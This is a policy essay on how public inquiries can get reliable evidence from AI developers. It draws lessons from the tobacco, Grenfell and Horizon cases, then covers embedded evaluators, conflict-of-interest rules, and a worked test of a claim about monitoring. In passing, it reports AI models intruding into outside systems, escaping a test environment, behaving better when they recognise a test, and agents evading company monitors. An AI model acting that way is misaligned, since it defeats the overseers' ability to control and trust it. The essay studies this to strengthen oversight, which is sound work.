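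This careful design still had a weakness, because most of the farmers had treated the conventional maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the European Union decided to withdraw that same month. The GM maize therefore did well partly because the conventional maize did badly. A later analysis found that the GM maize would probably still have an advantage without atrazine, but a smaller one. The government opposed commercial growing of the beet and the rape. It conditionally approved the maize, but its maker, Bayer, then abandoned it.

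An AI inquiry could face the same problem with comparisons. A developer might show that its new model is safer than last year's, but this would be weak evidence of safety if last year's model was unusually easy to misuse. Even if independent testers ran the comparison, the inquiry would still need to ask what they compared the model with.

### The manufacturers in the Grenfell Tower inquiry

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread up the outside of the building through cladding panels made by the French subsidiary of the American company Arconic. Celotex made most of the insulation behind the panels, and Kingspan made a little of it. All three manufacturers became core participants in the statutory inquiry that followed, so they could make statements through their lawyers and suggest questions.

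The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold these products. It described "deliberate and sustained strategies to manipulate the testing processes, misrepresent test data" and mislead the market.

- Arconic had known since fire tests in 2004 and 2005 that its panels burned far more dangerously when bent into box shapes, called cassettes, than when riveted flat. It kept this from the British body that certified them. Grenfell had cassettes.
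- Celotex's insulation failed a large fire test in early 2014. Before a second test, which it passed, the company added fire-resistant boards to the rig, and it left them out of its account of the test when it marketed the product.
- Kingspan relied for years on a test from 2005, although it had since changed the product and later tests had gone badly. It withdrew the test report in October 2020, shortly before its witnesses were due to testify.

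Arconic denied that it had sold an unsafe product or misled anyone. Kingspan accepted that it had made mistakes but said they had not caused the fire.

The inquiry could compel the manufacturers to produce internal emails, and its lawyers could question the people who had written them about their contents. A committee that had only invited the manufacturers to describe their testing might have heard about three successful tests. Jonathan Roper, a junior product manager at Celotex in his early twenties at the time, testified that he had been uncomfortable about hiding the boards and accepted that the company had misled the market, whereas a chief executive might truthfully have said that he knew nothing about the boards.

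Roper and the other witnesses had some protection. Early in 2020, lawyers for several people involved in the tower's refurbishment warned that their clients might refuse to answer questions for fear of incriminating themselves. The inquiry's chair, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, asked the Attorney General for an undertaking, and in February the Attorney General promised that prosecutors would not use what individuals said at the hearings as evidence against them. Prosecutors could still use documents, including emails. Some survivors and bereaved families objected that people who might have contributed to the deaths were getting special treatment. Their objection is understandable, but without the undertaking many witnesses could have refused to answer, and the police would have had no more evidence as a result.

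The undertaking made no difference to witnesses who refused to testify. Three current or former Arconic employees living outside Britain declined, citing a 1968 French law that restricts giving commercial information to foreign proceedings. The inquiry did not accept that the law prevented them from testifying, but it had no practical way to compel them. It could still use their emails. Claude Schmidt, the president of the French subsidiary, did testify. This is an encouraging precedent for an inquiry that wants to question AI engineers in California, because having the files made the missing testimony less damaging.

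The organisations meant to check the manufacturers also did badly. The Building Research Establishment, which ran Celotex's test, did not mention the extra boards in its report. The British Board of Agrément, which issued certificates for Arconic's and Kingspan's products, depended on manufacturers for its income, and the inquiry found it too willing to accommodate them. These cases suggest that outside auditors may not make an AI company's claims reliable, because a separate firm can still let its client decide what goes into the test.

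### Fujitsu and the Horizon software

The Post Office's Horizon software recorded sales and cash in thousands of British branches. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually blamed the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. More than 900 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015 in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Horizon's supplier, the British company ICL and later its owner, Fujitsu, provided the data and some of the witnesses.

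Courts relied on Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, as an expert on whether Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, worked. Jenkins knew the system well, and in 2010 he testified for the prosecution at the trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress. The jury convicted her. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

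English law made this worse because, since 2000, courts had presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Sub-postmasters had no such evidence, because Fujitsu held the error records. Even the Post Office could get only a limited number of detailed transaction records each year without paying extra, and it often prosecuted without them.

Several outsiders uncovered part of the truth. Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm hired by the Post Office, reported in 2013 that it had found software defects, and the Post Office later ended the firm's work. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, revealed that its staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2019 more than 500 sub-postmasters won a High Court case in which their own expert had examined Fujitsu's error logs. The Post Office had resisted disclosing those logs, and Fujitsu produced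 thousands of earlier versions only after the trial evidence had finished.

The government set up an inquiry in 2020 without legal powers and made it statutory in 2021. Fujitsu and the Post Office became core participants. Documents from the inquiry showed that a Fujitsu team had reviewed part of the software in 1998, before it reached most branches, and had found the code so poor that they suggested rewriting it. In one place the programmers had used several lines of code to reverse the sign of a number, which needs only one. In January 2024 Paul Patterson, the head of Fujitsu's European business, admitted to the inquiry that the company had known about bugs from the start and that some of its staff's witness statements for court had omitted them.

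The inquiry could compel evidence, but the Post Office's disclosure was still incomplete and repeatedly late, partly because its searches had wrongly removed documents as duplicates. In 2023 a campaigner used a freedom of information request to get a document that the inquiry should already have had. The chair, Sir Wyn Williams, called the failures "grossly unsatisfactory" and said he would make future demands under his statutory powers, with criminal penalties for failing to comply. He had to postpone Jenkins's testimony more than once because of late documents, and Jenkins did not testify until June 2024.

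As with Horizon, the supplier of an AI system holds the logs. The legal presumption that computers work correctly is just as relevant to AI. If an AI system wrongly flags someone for fraud, that person will be in much the same position as Misra unless a court or an inquiry makes the supplier show how the system reached its result.

### Exclusion or disclosure

| Inquiry | Industry's role | On the panel? | What did most to establish the facts |
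|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco hearing, 1994 | Witnesses | No | A leak, then disclosure in lawsuits |
| Stewart group, 1999–2000 | Witnesses, later co-funders of research | No | Existing studies, then research that independent scientists chose |
| GM Science Review, 2003 | Panel members | Yes | Published studies and government field trials |
| Grenfell Tower inquiry, 2017–2024 | Core participants | No | Company files and the staff who wrote them |
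| Horizon inquiry, from 2020 | Core participants | No | Company files, an earlier court case and former staff |

None of these inquiries reached the truth by refusing to hear from the industry, and a ban on contact would not have given them the evidence they needed. Where companies were hiding something, the facts came from their own documents, which it took a court, an inquiry with legal powers or a leak to obtain. Where nobody yet knew the answer, as with phones and farmland wildlife, investigators needed new research that the companies did not control.

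Keeping companies off a panel protects its judgement and credibility, but does not improve the facts it has to judge. No one could object that a phone company had helped write the Stewart group's conclusion that phones were probably safe. The GM review may have reached equally sound conclusions, but part of the argument about it concerned who had taken part.

These cases aren't a representative sample of inquiries. They are all famous, three of them because the files came out. If a company successfully hides a problem from an inquiry, the inquiry's report will look the same as one that correctly found no problem. The cases are therefore better evidence that documents can expose concealment than that inquiries usually discover it.

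Past inquiries also show how slowly industry evidence can come out. Brown & Williamson's memo stayed private for about 30 years, and the 1998 review of Horizon's code for more than 20. The Grenfell inquiry used statutory powers to get its evidence, but only after people had died. OpenAI's three-month delay in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion was short by comparison, but AI capabilities change much faster than cigarettes or cladding did.

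### The tobacco analogy

The case for treating AI companies like tobacco companies doesn't depend on AI being as deadly as cigarettes. Gilmore and colleagues argue that the conflict of interest behind Article 5.3 is between a company's aim of maximising profit and a government's duty to the public, and that people misunderstand the article when they attribute the conflict to tobacco itself. In their view, the product determines only how much harm follows if nobody addresses the conflict. By this reasoning, any company whose sales a policy could affect should stay out of the policy's development, though officials may need to consult it later on implementation.

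AI companies also share some features that made the tobacco industry hard to regulate. They know more about their products' dangers than officials do, offer voluntary commitments while legislators consider binding rules, and fund researchers in the field. Gilmore and colleagues describe "distracting" tobacco research, which could be technically sound but drew attention to other causes of disease. A developer that funded excellent research on biological weapons but none on users' mental health could have a similar effect unintentionally. Because the tobacco companies' deception became clear only decades later, the lack of comparable proof against AI companies today is not very reassuring.

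But the argument from profit is too broad. It would apply equally to companies that make vaccines, aircraft or solar panels, and few people think a government should wait until aircraft safety rules are nearly finished before consulting manufacturers. WHO's guidelines call the conflict "fundamental and irreconcilable" on narrower grounds, because the tobacco industry's product is addictive and has been proven to cause disease and death. Cigarettes harm people when used as intended, so a successful tobacco policy reduces the industry's sales. Most governments, by contrast, want their citizens to use more AI, safely. AI developers can share much of that aim, and a disaster would hurt them too.

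The tobacco and AI industries also differ in how much outsiders can find out without their help. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer by interviewing patients in British hospitals, without help from any tobacco company. Governments could therefore exclude the industry from policy and still know the most important fact about its product. Interviewing the public could not have revealed that an unreleased OpenAI model was escaping its test environment. A government that cut off contact with AI developers would lose information it couldn't get elsewhere, unless it first gained the power to demand it.

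AI companies have also behaved differently from tobacco companies so far. Tobacco executives denied for decades that their product was dangerous. Anthropic told an Australian committee that the industry needed to slow down, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents that embarrassed them. Such candour can benefit the companies commercially, and OpenAI's disclosures were sometimes late. Still, no court has found that an AI company ran anything like the campaign of deception that Judge Kessler described.

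The second argument is stronger on whether governments should talk to AI companies, but the first is stronger on what governments should let them write. Article 5.3's rules requiring companies to provide information, punishing false statements and rejecting voluntary codes as a substitute for law would make sense for AI, because they don't depend on the product being lethal. Its rejection of all partnerships is harder to justify while bodies like the AI Security Institute rely on developers for access to models.

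For most questions about AI evidence, Grenfell is a better comparison than tobacco. Insulation is useful, and nobody wanted to abolish the companies that made it. Customers and the government both wanted it to be safe. But the manufacturers had a commercial reason to pass a particular test and say little about how they had passed it, and the people who certified the results depended on them for business. An AI developer whose new model must pass a safety test before a planned release date is in much the same position.

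## Safeguards for independent evidence

The testers and certifiers in the Grenfell case showed that conflicts of interest can arise without direct employment by a company. An inquiry into AI has to guard against these conflicts too, and it has to start before it hears any witnesses.

### Before the hearings

An inquiry can't make findings on subjects outside its terms of reference, so narrow terms can protect a company more than testimony can. To guard against this, Britain's Covid-19 inquiry consulted the public on its draft terms in 2022. It received more than 20,000 responses, and its chair, Heather Hallett, then asked the government to add subjects such as the pandemic's effect on children. For an AI inquiry, a good check is whether the terms cover models that a company has built but not released, since one of those was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. Companies can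 respond to these consultations too, and each added subject takes time that a ten-week committee doesn't have.

Experts should also declare their interests, including grants, free computing time, consultancy fees, shares and any talks about a job, with dates and amounts. Shares are easy to overlook, because a professor who left an AI company years ago may still hold stock worth more than a university salary. Dates should be required, since the published letters about Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic did not give the date the talks began. Declarations fail if nobody checks them, or if the people who read them don't know how much to discount what the expert says.

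*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested that second problem on 147 students with jars of coins. Some students saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Others acted as advisers, who could examine the jar closely and suggest a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

| What the adviser's pay rewarded | Adviser's average suggestion | Average guess |
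|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

The students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6, compared with $3.35 for those who didn't. But their advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses still went up. Advisers earned the most, and guessers the least, when the conflict was disclosed. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, as in the Crawford and Sobel model, or felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned.

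Later experiments suggest ways to make disclosure work better. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that when advisers disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted their advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A clerk should therefore read out an expert's interests, and inquiry members should discuss the evidence after the expert has left. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to avoid it if they had to disclose it. Inquiries therefore have a reason to announce their disclosure rules before recruiting experts.

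Professionals also use disclosures crudely. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if industry had funded its trial, but they marked down rigorous trials as much as weak ones. Committee members could make the same mistake with a careful study by an AI company, so they need someone who can assess the work even when the company has declared its interest.

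### Who advises and who decides

A technical adviser without industry ties can tell committee members which documents should exist. The US Congress had an office of such advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until it cut the office's funding in 1995. For frontier AI, such advisers are hard to find. A committee could hire a statistician or a specialist in testing safety-critical software, and put questions about particular models to people with industry ties. It would then need a rule about what the people with ties may do, and two scientific bodies have rules worth comparing.

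| | US National Academies | International Agency for Research on Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone with a conflict be a full member? | Yes, if the Academies judge the conflict unavoidable and disclose it | No |
| What can that person do? | Everything other members do | Answer questions and join discussions, but not chair, write about cancer data or take part in the evaluation |
| What can outsiders see beforehand? | Proposed members, with time to comment | Participants and their declared interests |

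The Academies' rule works only if they find the conflict. Krimsky and Schwab (2017) reported that 6 of the 20 members of an Academies committee on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that the report did not disclose, though the Academies disputed this. Under the cancer agency's rule, a specialist with a conflict can still try to persuade people in the room. Christopher Portier, who had ties to an environmental group, was the invited specialist at the agency's 2015 meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate. He soon became a paid consultant to lawyers suing the manufacturer, Monsanto, and critics of the agency have cited this to challenge its finding ever since.

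The cancer agency's rule still suits frontier AI better, because an OpenAI or Anthropic engineer could explain how a monitoring system works without helping to decide whether it is good enough. It also answers the question in Chi Onwurah's House of Commons letter about Clifford, because it treats some conflicts as too serious for recusal to resolve. Recusal also requires someone to classify every decision. McDonald told Clifford to withdraw from any that could give Anthropic "a disproportionate benefit", which is hard to judge when so much of an agency's research involves AI.

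Poorer participants may need money to take part. In the 1970s, a Canadian inquiry into a pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley, led by the judge Thomas Berger, gave Indigenous and environmental groups about C$1.8 million. The groups had to show a distinct interest, a record of concern and a lack of funds, and account for their spending. Berger recommended delaying the pipeline for ten years. An AI inquiry could pay for a small charity to hire an engineer for a month, or for a website operator to reconstruct what an agent had done. Whoever hands out the money also chooses the critics, so the funding criteria should be public.

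### During the hearings

Demanding a named document gets more out of a company than asking a general question. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The evaluation group METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

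The public sentence was defensible, but a committee that asked Anthropic whether AI had doubled the company's pace would probably have heard "not yet". The full report, requested by title and date, would have shown how close the answer was. A committee can only request a document it knows exists, so the list of tests should come first. A company can also hide the relevant page among thousands of others.

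Putting a witness under oath adds a penalty for false statements, but it does little when the witness is asked for an opinion, as in Ron Wyden's question about nicotine. "On what date did your security team first record this?" is a better question for a sworn witness than "Do you take security seriously?"

Opposing experts are most useful when they have the same files. Australian courts often ask them to meet, write down where they agree and disagree, and then give evidence together. A committee could do this with a company's engineer and an outside researcher who had both read the same logs. It would learn which of their disagreements were about facts and which were about how much risk is acceptable. The method can still favour the more fluent speaker, and two experts trained in the same laboratory may share a mistaken assumption.

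Confidential sessions address the objection that an answer would reveal trade secrets. Members see the material, and the public gets a summary of their conclusions and the kind of evidence they relied on. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is trying this now. On 27 November 2026 it asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of a METR report on how far AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, arguing that the redacted material could speed up other developers but accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a copy in confidence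 by 11 December.

Anthropic's reason for refusing concerns publication, so it hardly applies to a confidential copy unless the company expects a leak. Since eleven MPs and their staff might well leak a copy, Anthropic could instead let members and an adviser read the report in a supervised room. If it refuses that too, the committee will learn more from the second refusal than from the first. The committee should write the public summary itself, because a company could leave out whatever it liked without outsiders knowing.

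Whistleblowers can help when documents are missing or an inquiry doesn't know to ask for them. A British act of 1892 makes it an offence to punish someone for giving evidence to a parliamentary committee or a royal commission, but it offers little protection to an engineer in San Francisco. California's SB 53 protects some AI staff who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities, but it may not cover reports to a committee in London or Canberra. Staff may also stay quiet for fear of losing money. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until May 2024, people who criticised the company after leaving risked losing shares they had already earned. An inquiry can ask each company to promise in writing that nobody will lose a job, shares or a legal claim for speaking to it, and can treat a refusal as a reason to examine that company more closely.

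### Testing and reporting required by law

Hearings can show that a company's account is incomplete, but someone still has to find the missing information. A government tester with a legal right to access models could find some of it, but Britain's AI Security Institute has no such right. In a written answer on 3 December, recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the government said that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment. Anthropic had declined such a test three months earlier, so the answer can't mean that the institute tests every leading model.

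The European Union has gone further with Article 92 of its AI Act, which lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including its source code, if the company's documents don't settle whether the company has complied or if an expert panel warns of a serious risk. According to Xinhua, Australia's Joint Select Committee proposed letting companies train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. That condition would affect only companies that want to train there.

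Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testers with access only to finished models would also have missed the worst events of that year. The Hugging Face intrusion arose during development, long before the final version that outsiders usually test. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Any right of access should therefore cover internal models and the monitoring around them.

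Mandatory incident reports would stop companies from choosing when to disclose. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the Medicare intrusion to tell Services Australia. A 15-day limit would have brought the news forward by at least two weeks, but SB 53 probably would not have applied, because its definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. A useful law would have to cover unauthorised access to other people's systems even if nobody gets hurt, and name a recipient who will read the reports.

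A reporting deadline could not have helped until OpenAI discovered the intrusion. A company that watches its agents less closely has less to report, so a reporting law on its own gives companies a slight incentive not to look. The law also needs a duty to monitor and someone to compare the reports with what victims and outside researchers find.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies offered to let outside evaluators check their companies from the inside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of these evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

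Six days later, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One was Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize in 2024 for work behind modern AI. The document's five conditions are a good standard for judging what Anthropic and OpenAI did next.

| Condition in the letter | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: no ownership, other significant business or pay that depends on findings | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
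| Several evaluators with different expertise | Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture | OpenAI also uses Apollo, Goodfire and METR |
| Publication, with narrow and time-limited redaction | No veto; Anthropic can redact set categories | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Anthropic can end the arrangement | OpenAI rules on requests for more access; complaints can go to a board committee |
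| Access equal to that of senior staff | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Six weeks with a handful of models |

On paper, Anthropic's terms for METR are better than OpenAI's for Transluce. METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and may say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified, according to a Ukrainian report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like".

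OpenAI's other agreements are also narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that it may publicly explain the limits of its work. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a term barring Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that no assessor could read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed yet for such work and that it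 expected to deepen these relationships.

By 4 December, the limits on access were already causing problems. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

#### Who pays, who selects and who may publish

METR and Transluce take no fees from the companies they assess, so they have no fee to lose over an unwelcome finding. Some of the others are less clearly independent. Accenture announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, which looks like the "significant commercial business" that the letter's signatories wanted to rule out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists Accenture as an evaluator. The post's first criterion for independence is that an evaluator holds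 no equity in the company. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz recounts a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Accenture and Goodfire may do good work, but an inquiry should treat them more like contractors than auditors.

The companies chose all of these evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff. That would be reasonable as a security check, but it lets the company reject a particular critic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, and its main point is selection. Gyges notes that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic could also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.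 The letter's signatories have interests too, since several of them run organisations that would do this kind of evaluation.

METR's first results from inside Anthropic provide some evidence on both sides. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The social ties didn't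 stop METR from publishing this awkward judgment about its host.

However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, which began in August, the company could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. Because a faster race is itself a danger, withholding such information can protect both the public and the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

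A public body could remove much of the conflict of interest by charging developers a levy, choosing the evaluators and guaranteeing their access by law. Britain's mobile-phone programme similarly used industry money without letting the industry choose the research. The Australian committee recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, so Anthropic would presumably accept some version of this.

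A law would not stop evaluators from becoming attached to the company staff they work beside, or from hoping to work for the company themselves. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and an inquiry should ask to see those terms. It should also ask for the whole agreement before calling an evaluator as a witness, because the evaluator may have agreed not to disclose the most useful information.

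### From draft to findings

Once an inquiry starts drafting its report, a company could influence the text without the public knowing. Publishing a list of meetings helps a little, but an entry such as "discussion of AI policy" tells readers almost nothing. A more useful entry would list the attendees, the documents exchanged and any wording the company proposed. If the inquiry also publishes its drafts, readers can compare the wording before and after each meeting. Companies can avoid this scrutiny by suggesting changes by phone, so drafters should also have to record informal requests.

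The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, publishes a full record of its review process, including drafts, reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. One volume of its latest assessment drew more than 78,000 comments. The record does not guarantee that anyone acts on a good objection. The panel's 2007 report wrongly suggested that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, although reviewers had questioned the passage. But outsiders could later see from the record that reviewers had raised the problem and the authors had not dealt with it.

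An AI inquiry needs a shorter record, covering only the contested company claims that affect a finding. For each claim, the record could state what the company said, what evidence the inquiry requested and received, who checked it and what remained uncertain. Readers of the final report could then tell which claims the inquiry had confirmed, for example from logs, and which rested only on the company's word.

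Companies should also be able to correct factual errors, as warning letters already allow in British statutory inquiries. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, sends an agency its draft report, publishes the agency's comments and explains whether it accepts them. If an AI company objects that an alert took four minutes, not fourteen, and the log shows this is right, the inquiry should change the number. But if the company objects that the word "inadequate" is unfair, the inquiry can keep the word and print the objection.

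### One claim from submission to finding

OpenAI testified in October about new monitoring. Suppose it had gone further and written in a submission to the Australian committee, "The safeguards we have added since June would have caught the Medicare intrusion." This quotation is invented, but any developer might make a similar claim after an accident.

The terms of reference come into play first, because the model was internal and an inquiry into products on the market could not examine it. The technical adviser then turns the sentence into something testable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building whole assessments this way, by verifying or falsifying a developer's specific safety claims. Here "caught" could mean that

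1. the monitoring covered the run in question;
2. it flagged what the model was doing;
3. a person read the alert;
4. that person stopped the model before it reached non-public data.

The company's sentence is true in the sense that matters to Australians only if all four hold.

The inquiry asks for the logs of the June run, the monitor's current settings, the staff rota and every test of the monitor on that run, including failures. It also asks when each safeguard began. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. It also found that when its tests began, the company was not monitoring runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models, so the committee would need to find out whether the June model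 would now be covered.

For the second condition, outside testers replay the June logs through the current monitor. A pass proves little on its own, because engineers may have tuned the monitor on that incident. The testers therefore add 20 intrusions that the company hasn't seen. Even if the monitor flags all 20, it could miss up to about 14 per cent of such intrusions, at 95 per cent confidence.

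Whether the third condition is met depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose there are 100,000 agent runs a day, of which 10 are intrusions. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of intrusions and 1 per cent of harmless runs produces 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If staff can read only 100 alerts a day, picked at random, the chance that a given intrusion is flagged and its alert read that day is about 9 per cent. The company could truthfully report that its monitor catches 90 per cent of intrusions even though its staff miss about 90 per cent of them. Staff would find many more intrusions if the alerts were ranked well, so the inquiry should ask how the company ranks them.

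At the hearing, the engineer who runs the monitor answers questions under oath alongside an outside expert who has read the same logs. The clerk has already read out who funds the expert. The inquiry moves questions about how to evade the monitor to a confidential session. It also invites the people who were on call in June, because they know whether anyone reads the alerts overnight. The company promises in writing not to punish them.

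Suppose the monitor passes the replay and catches 18 of the 20 new intrusions, but the company can't show that anyone would have read the June alert in time. The inquiry sends the company the factual paragraphs. The company points out that one of the two missed intrusions used a tool its agents don't have, and the testers agree, so the figure becomes 18 of 19. The company also asks the inquiry to say that its safeguards "would very likely have prevented" the intrusion. The inquiry declines, publishes the request and records this finding:

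> The current monitoring flags the June run and detected 18 of 19 new test intrusions. We have seen no evidence that staff would have acted before the model reached non-public data. We do not accept that the safeguards would have caught the intrusion.
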